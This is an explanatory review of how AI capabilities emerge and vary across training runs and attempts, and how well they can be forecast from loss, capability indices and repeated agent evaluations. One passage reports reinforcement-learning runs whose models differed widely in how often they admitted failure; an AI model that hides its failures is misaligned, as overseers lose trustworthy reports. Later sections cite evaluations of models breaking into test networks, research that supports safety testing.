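*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some skills depend on finding the right sparse attention pattern, and that a network makes almost no progress on such a skill until training happens to find the pattern. Most language models are transformers, which use attention heads to move information between tokens. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the result. An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of the available tokens matter.

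Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run had 154 saved copies, or checkpoints. One task gave the model a string that began with 1 and ended with 9, then the same string without its last digit. The researchers counted the skill as having emerged if the model's most probable next token was the missing 9. Some of the smaller models never acquired the skill. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, but at different points in training, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. A run that failed might therefore have succeeded with more training.

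Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 training steps. Attention patterns changed over the same interval. On the repetition task, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus it, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied.

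Such a coincidence does not show that the attention patterns cause the skill, so the team tested for causation by patching. They gave the prompt to the first checkpoint that had the skill and recorded each head's attention pattern. Then they gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just before it, forced one head at a time to use the later pattern, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. When they then patched the 16 heads with the largest effects together, the earlier model gave the correct answer most of the probability that the later one did. Its parameters were unchanged, so it could already do the rest of the computation and had failed mainly because of where its heads attended.

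The team chose those 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a strong result more likely. Different prompts do share some important heads, though. When Baherwani and colleagues compared prompts for the repetition task in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads overlapped by about 23% on average, against 5% for heads picked at random. The models also became able to solve different prompts at different times, so they did not learn even this simple skill all at once.

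Artificial tasks gave clearer evidence because the correct pattern is known. In one, the model sees 16 binary digits and must produce 16 new ones, each depending on three of the originals. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped each time the model found which digits one of the outputs depended on. Models with different seeds found them in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, training became smooth and almost immediate. In another task, models learned easily with shorter inputs but made no progress in 10,000 steps with longer ones, and the same nudge removed the difficulty.

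This could also explain why larger models are more likely to succeed. Adding heads consistently helped on the artificial tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. If each had a 5% chance of finding it during training, a model with 8 heads would succeed in 34% of runs, one with 16 in 56%, and one with 32 in 81%. Real skills often need several heads to work together, so the true curve would differ, but the probability of success would still rise gradually with size.

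### Stable scores across fifty runs

Other researchers have trained the same model many times and found little variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the five existing ones, giving ten for each of five Pythia sizes. Models of the same size scored similarly on the multiple-choice and word-prediction tests they could do at all. Only two of the fifty runs were clear outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had spikes in their loss during training.

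Baherwani and colleagues appear to have studied these same runs, since the model sizes, the number of seeds and the 154 checkpoints all match. The models seem both stable and random mostly because the teams measured different things.

A benchmark score averages over many skills, so luck in learning individual skills tends to cancel out. Suppose that a test draws equally on 100 separate skills and that each training run has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. The standard deviation of the score between runs is only 5 points, even though any two runs differ on about half of the skills. Van der Wal and colleagues found signs of such hidden differences. They measured how often models from two runs chose the same answer, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5, which on a four-option test with evenly spread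 answers means giving the same answer to about five questions in eight.

Copies of a model can also differ after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the copies averaged 73% correct, but two copies gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five Pythia runs at each model size. The copies came to agree on common words, but their predictions for rare words ended up further apart than before training. Skills that depend on rare material may therefore vary the most between copies, though the study did not test this.

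Test difficulty also matters, because a test that every model fails can't reveal differences between them. On four of the PolyPythias tests, all the models performed at chance. The largest of these studies, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), had the same limitation. Its ten models had 7 billion parameters each and differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was below one percentage point on most of 13 benchmarks, but they averaged 26% on standard MMLU, which is barely above chance. The ten models were trained on only 210 billion tokens, and a single 13-billion-parameter model that was trained for longer saw its MMLU score jump at around 800 billion. It is unknown whether the scores of ten such larger models would have jumped at the same point.

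Ten runs can also miss an uncommon outcome altogether. If each run has a one in ten chance of learning a skill, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten will learn it. Even the ordinary spread between runs is hard to estimate from only a few. The 2026 study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, with a 95% interval for that standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

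*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a stronger form of stability, citing experiments in which models with the same loss on the same training data had the same capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. If this held for every skill, Zhao and colleagues could not have found groups of models with almost the same loss on general text but very different results on MMLU. The two findings are compatible if loss predicts broad averages well but predicts single skills badly when they are near their threshold. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but the evidence comes from small models.

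### One run at the frontier

Nearly all the direct evidence for bimodal skills comes from networks with fewer than a billion parameters, from partly reset models, or from tasks as simple as copying a string. Repeating the experiments on the most capable models would be extremely expensive. In *Pythia* (2023), EleutherAI's researchers estimated that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing, so they trained one copy of each model. Single runs remain common in research on models far smaller than today's best, and *SPICE* (2026) gives cost as the reason. A leading developer is very unlikely to repeat a full frontier training run just to see how much the results vary, so the public sees only one result, and nobody has observed the distribution it came from.

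Luck may matter less for large models. In most of the experiments, larger models succeeded more often, so a skill that half of the small models learn could be one that a frontier model always learns. But some skills are barely within a frontier model's reach, and whether it learns those may be as uncertain as whether the smallest Pythia models learned to copy a string. There is no direct evidence for either possibility at that scale.

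For a decision about a model that already exists, the missing distribution matters little. An evaluator can test that model directly, and if it can carry out a network attack, it makes no difference whether 5% or 95% of its possible siblings could have done so. (Randomness between one model's attempts is a separate matter, which extra attempts can measure.)

A single training run is much weaker evidence about the recipe than about the model it produced. A model that has learned a skill shows that the recipe can produce it. But if the model lacks the skill, even a perfect test rules out very little about the recipe, because a recipe that succeeds in 90% of runs still fails in one of ten. Someone who starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely should still give a second run a one-in-three chance of succeeding after one failure. A claim such as "models of this size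 cannot do this" therefore needs evidence from more than one model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the same warning in its summary for general readers.

Developers can learn something about the spread without a second full run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, half with different starting numbers and half with different data orders. Benchmarks on which these models varied more were also the ones on which scores fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Developers can therefore use these fluctuations to estimate ordinary noise between seeds, but not to detect a second group of runs with very different scores. In the invented example, a failed run would stay at about 5% at every late checkpoint, even though other runs score 80%.

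Another option is to repeat only the later stages of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) ran the last phase of pretraining for its open models several times with different data orders and averaged the resulting parameters. The averaged model worked at least as well as the best single copy. Such repeats show how much chance affects the result after the runs separate, but not how much it affected the earlier stages, which the runs share.

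Models trained the same way can differ in ways that matter for safety. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes repeated runs of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. The resulting models reached similar accuracy but differed widely in how often they admitted failure, though this variation did not appear in every case. Where it does occur, a developer who retrains a model and gets the same accuracy cannot assume that the new copy will report its mistakes as often as the old one did.

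## How well can a model's capabilities be forecast before it is tested?

Before a large training run, developers want to know what the model will be able to do, and so does anyone who has to prepare safeguards for it. Developers usually predict the model's pretraining loss from the computation it will use, then predict its test scores from that loss. The first prediction is much more reliable than the second. Both leave out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for a large share of what models can do.

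### From computation to loss to scores

For the first step, the developer trains a series of small models and fits a curve such as

loss(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

where C is the computation, E is a floor that the loss never goes below, and k and a are positive constants. Extending the curve to a larger C gives the forecast. Luck adds little error here, since repeated runs of one recipe end with almost the same loss. The larger danger is that the recipe changes. If the developer switches to different text or a new architecture, or runs out of fresh text and starts repeating it, the old curve may no longer apply.

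For the second step, the developer plots the small models' scores against their losses and extends that line too. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, which suggests a formula like

score = g + s × max(η − loss, 0)

where g is the score from guessing, η is the threshold, and s is the number of points gained per unit of loss. Take an invented test with g = 25%, η = 2.2 and s = 150 points. A model with a forecast loss of 2.1 should score 40%. If its loss turns out to be 2.12, it will score 37%, which is a small miss. But if the loss forecast is perfect and the threshold is really 2.1, the model will do no better than guessing. When all the small models are still guessing, their scores give no clue to s and show only that η is lower than any loss reached so far. A dangerous skill that no existing model has is exactly this case.

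### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known early success is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI forecast how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−β)

where α and β are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group that OpenAI plotted and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

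The logarithm of a pass rate behaves much like a loss, which helps explain why the method worked. But the method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI also described a test called hindsight neglect, which measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Scores had worsened as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

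### The trouble with wrong answers

Many of the tests whose scores researchers try to forecast are multiple choice. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where computation stops predicting scores on such tests. They ran five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks and tracked each question separately.

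A multiple-choice score starts from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The evaluator then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and awards a mark if the correct option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the original probability rose with computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong, and awarding marks weakened it further.

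Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose that three models of increasing size give the correct answer a probability of 2%, 4% and 8%, while the most likely wrong answer gets 1%, 6% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer doubles each time, yet the first and third models get the question right and the second gets it wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong options usually gain probability along with the correct one as models grow, but very irregularly. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on a wrong one could vary by several orders of magnitude.

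Schaeffer's 2023 paper used the Brier score to smooth out apparent jumps, but in the 2024 paper the Brier score did not restore predictability. A smooth curve can still be hard to extend. The 2024 paper proposes forecasting the probability a model gives to each wrong option on each question, and leaves open whether anyone can do this accurately.

Averaging over many questions only partly solves the problem. Shifts in probability among the wrong options don't cancel out as random measurement errors do, because an extra point of probability on one wrong option may lower the score while the same point on another has no effect. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Gadre and others in which results averaged over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than results on single tasks.

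Scores on single tasks often change irregularly as models are scaled up. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also change the trend completely. A forecaster who finds a simple trend on one test therefore can't assume that the next test will show one.

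### Seeing a skill early through fine-tuning

When every existing model is guessing, one option is to make the skill appear sooner. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models directly on a task and found that they began to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning earlier, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further. The team described the movement as

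η(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and c are constants fitted to the data. They measured the threshold with smaller and smaller sets of examples, then extended the curve down to the handful that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of when an ordinary, untuned model will acquire the skill.

The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks where the answer was already known. They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, that scored at or near chance, then checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four forecasts of the threshold loss were within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers also left out the most advanced small copies to measure how far ahead the method could forecast. The first models to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much computation as the models used for the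 earliest successful forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times as much on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common sense.

These distances are short. The largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times as much computation to train as the 13-billion-parameter version, so a forecast of this kind would not have spanned the gap. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI's coding forecast spanned a thousandfold increase in computation, but that forecast was easier because it covered tasks that small models could already do sometimes. Snell and colleagues also compared candidate formulas on the same four benchmarks, whose thresholds they knew, so their method may do worse on a new benchmark.

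Snell and colleagues' harder example was APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming problems on which Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models, they predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The forecast can't be checked because no Llama 2 model of that size exists. On Llama 2's curve, a difference of only 0.15 in loss separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, so a margin of 0.1 can cover a wide range of model sizes.

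The fine-tuning method may be weakest for agents, the systems whose skills now worry evaluators most. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well when a model must combine many skills. An agent breaking into a network, for example, has to search, write code, notice its mistakes and change its plan. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the small model already has, or it may speed up learning that would otherwise have needed a larger model.

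### OpenAI's loss record

Developers had published little about the losses of their leading models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of losses since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's skills mostly come from one process, learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e^loss, so the log-perplexity he reports is the loss. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

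*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these losses use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raised the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token from 40% to 47%. A forecaster would have had no reason to expect new mathematics from that change alone.

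In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published losses by release date, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The new rate is a rough estimate because each line is based on so few models, but a forecaster who extended the old trend at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

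The bend is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to computation. Faster growth in computation or better training methods could produce it. Steady growth in computation alone would not be enough, because on a fixed curve each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists several doubts about the data. The set of held-out code is small, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons between older and newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, and the 2024 change in how text is split would not by itself explain a bend in the curve in 2026.

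Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects in the same article that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for risk forecasts. OpenAI can now say that groundbreaking mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76, but it learned this by building the model. A forecast of "transformative capabilities" at 0.70 does not identify a skill that an evaluator could prepare to test.

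### How reinforcement learning breaks the link

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Models with almost the same loss had very different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to his figures as presented in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The table shows those figures alongside a similar public index from the research group Epoch AI, with its 90% intervals. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

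| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7 to 143.1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
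| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9 to 139.4) |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, so a forecast from loss alone would have ranked it higher, but it scored about ten points lower on both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's. The gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 is small enough to be noise on Epoch AI's scale, but the gain to 3.7 is not. The two indices are not fully independent, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and uses much of its public data. According to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic also added many private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

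Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, most of which was not written to solve hard problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts can learn to find it half the time. The developer measures pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so that measurement can't reflect the improvement. The model also learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and according to Pachocki, this reasoning does not lower perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's index to reinforcement learning.

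A forecast of a finished model's scores must therefore also account for at least the reinforcement learning the model will receive and how long it may reason on each problem. The gains from reinforcement learning depend on which tasks the developer chooses as well as on the amount of training. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Du and colleagues' curves came from models that had not gone through such a stage, which is one reason to be careful about applying them to current systems.

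Pachocki's post also proposed common limits on loss that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's objections to using loss alone for such a limit also matter for forecasting. A developer can make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, by changing how it trains the model or formats the test text. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which would make loss an even poorer guide to capability. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

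### Trends in combined indices

Another approach extends the trend in finished models' results instead of using loss. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, described earlier. The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare two models tested on mostly different benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

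Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without such reasoning had improved by about 6. A change in training method can therefore make a forecast based on an earlier trend wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.7 in September 2024, and at six points a year the highest score would have reached about 143 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

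Within the reasoning period, the trend has predicted the best score well over short periods. A straight line through the nine record-setting models up to December 2025 predicts a best score of about 161 for June 2026, less than two points below Claude Fable 5's actual score. A line through all thirteen record-setting models up to June predicts about 168 for early November. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. This gap is larger than the usual uncertainty in a top model's score, about three points either way, but two models released close together can't establish a new rate of progress.

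Turning an index forecast into a forecast for a particular test adds more error. On a test with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.2 per point, the item response formula predicts a score of 40% for a model at 168 and 69% for a model at 174. The forecaster also has to know the test's difficulty already. If every model so far has scored zero, the forecaster can tell only that the difficulty is well above the best model's ability, because many values fit the data equally well. Forecasts from the index therefore have the same limitation as forecasts from loss.

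### Does a regular average say anything about one dangerous skill?

A model's score on a general capability index helps to forecast specific skills, because skills tend to improve together. A model with a much higher index than its predecessor will probably be better at writing exploits, even if nobody has tested it on them. But a particular skill can improve more slowly than the overall trend. Epoch AI checked four measures of progress for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. The measure built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code, showed none, and its results fitted a single straight line throughout. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. A forecaster who applied the faster overall trend to that test would have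 overestimated progress on it.

The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 161 and GPT-6 Astra 169, a difference of about seven months at the usual rate of progress. Sol never broke into AISI's Zero Energy network, while Astra broke in on every completed run. The eight-point difference was a good reason to expect stronger attacks in general, but no one could have predicted from it that Astra would reliably breach this network. A developer can also raise one skill by training on it heavily, or hold it down by removing relevant text from the training data, with little effect on the average score.

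The average is more useful for deciding when to test. If a new model's index is likely to be far above the last evaluated model's, earlier models' failures on dangerous tasks are poor evidence about the new one, and evaluators should plan to repeat those tests.

### What can be forecast so far

Developers can forecast a larger model's loss well if they keep the training recipe the same. Forecasters can predict average scores on familiar kinds of tests a few months ahead, usually closely, and they have a reasonable chance of predicting a larger model's success rate on tasks that smaller models already solve sometimes. All of these forecasts extend a pattern that is already visible. The November results show that even average scores can exceed what a good trend line predicts within half a year.

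The first appearance of a skill is much harder to forecast. Fine-tuning can give some warning, but this has been tested only across increases of about two to four times in computation, on short and well-defined tasks. Long agent tasks depend on reinforcement learning, tools and many linked skills, none of which a pretraining curve measures. Evaluators can extend the trend in time horizons for such tasks, but that trend is also an average over many of them. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing harder to measure, which makes forecasts harder to check too. A developer worried about a skill that no existing model has can't safely rely on a forecast, and needs to test the new model for that skill during training.

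## Why does the same model succeed on one attempt and fail on the next?

Once a model is finished, the luck of its training run no longer causes variation between tests, but one attempt still may not show whether the model can do a task. Attempts differ because of the way software generates the model's answers, the computers the model runs on, and whatever the model interacts with during the task.

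### Sampling, hardware and environment

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a 73% chance, and at 0.5 it has 88%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the highest-scoring token.

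Even with that setting, attempts can differ on ordinary systems. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the chip and on how many requests the server is processing at once. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

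An agent's success also depends on things outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable web services, limits on the number of requests, and rules for retrying after an error. In their tests, the researchers stopped any attempt still running after 120 seconds and marked it wrong, so a slow website could turn a success into a failure.

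The grader can also add noise if it is a language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports three complete repeats for each of two models. Across the repeats, the success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. Grading the same recorded attempts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

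The largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested three open models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests check the agent's repair. The models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and Mistral's Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and 0. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 problems ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

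Most published scores come from a single run through the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination ten times, and the gap between its highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The table gives the average percentage solved and the standard deviation between runs.

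| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

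Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six rows. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have badly underestimated that model.

Results on single tasks can vary a lot between runs even when the total score has a standard deviation of only one or two points, because luck on individual tasks mostly cancels out in the total, just as luck in learning individual skills does. Even if a coin flip decided each of 500 tasks, the total would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) makes the same point about agents that use websites, whose runs can have nearly identical totals but different results on many of the tasks.

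### How a small difference grows

A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, so once two attempts differ by one token, all their later probabilities can differ too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at the model's recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0.

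One of their examples comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Qwen3-32B attempted the same repair twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and made a working repair.

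The example shows how a change of wording could lead to a different result, but one pair of attempts can't show that it did. To find out, the researchers would have to restart many attempts from each wording and compare the success rates. Early separation also can't be the whole explanation, because attempts separate early on almost every task, including those the model always solves. Early separation affects the result only when some of the paths open to the model succeed and others fail.

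Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The probabilities of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the tokens of an exact-match answer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete about half of 69-step tasks. Its results vary most between attempts at around that length, even though it is equally reliable at every step.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the chances of passing each checkpoint to explain why agents rarely finish long office tasks. This assumes that the checkpoints are independent, but the paper's own cases show that they are not. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company as a customer in an accounting program but created an individual customer instead. The program gave no warning, and the agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record.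 Entering the customer correctly was worth one point out of 33, but the agent lost ten points because of the mistake.

When failures cluster in the same attempts, fewer attempts contain any failure, so a perfect attempt is more likely than multiplying the average checkpoint success rate would suggest. Scores also become more extreme, because an early choice decides much of the result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

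### At least once, or every time

Repeated attempts allow an evaluator to estimate three different quantities. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. If the model made m attempts at each of N tasks and succeeded cᵢ times on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

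pass^k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula counts the groups of k attempts that contain only failures and subtracts their share from 1. The second counts the groups that contain only successes.

The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) can differ widely from the chance that all three do (pass^3), as AISI's two simulated attacks show. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, C(4, 3) = 4 contain only failures and C(6, 3) = 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 17%. For Cooling Tower, which it completed in three of ten attempts, pass@3 is 71% and pass^3 is 1%.

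A simpler method is to estimate pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k as p^k, where p is the observed success rate. With few attempts, this tends to underestimate pass@k and overestimate pass^k, so researchers use the counting formulas instead. Those formulas work only when k is no larger than m, the number of attempts, so they can't estimate pass@100 from ten attempts.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of the SWE-Bench-Verified problems on one attempt. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It failed 47% every time and got mixed results on the remaining 37%. These results are far from those of both invented models described earlier. If it had a 34.4% chance on every problem, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 under 1%. If it always solved some problems and never solved the others, both would be 34.4%.

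Pass@k is the right measure for judging misuse if the user can retry easily and recognise a success. An attacker who breaks into a network will usually know that it worked, but a novice following a laboratory protocol might not. Someone who can't tell which of five answers is correct can only pick one at random, which brings the chance of success back to pass@1.

The risk of detection also matters. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads to the attacker's arrest with probability q. If the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before an arrest is

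p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 30%, this is 30% if every failure leads to arrest, 68% if one in five does, and 100% if none do. The formula assumes that p stays the same, but attackers may learn from failures and defenders may fix the weakness.

Pass^k is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day needs it to succeed every time, or needs a dependable way to catch the failures. DeepSWE-preview's 15.5% is a much better guide to that use than its 52.9%. In both cases, k should match the real situation, whether that is the number of tries an attacker can make or the number of jobs that must go right in a row.

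### Some tasks vary and others don't

Mixed results tend to come from tasks near the limit of a model's ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of them.

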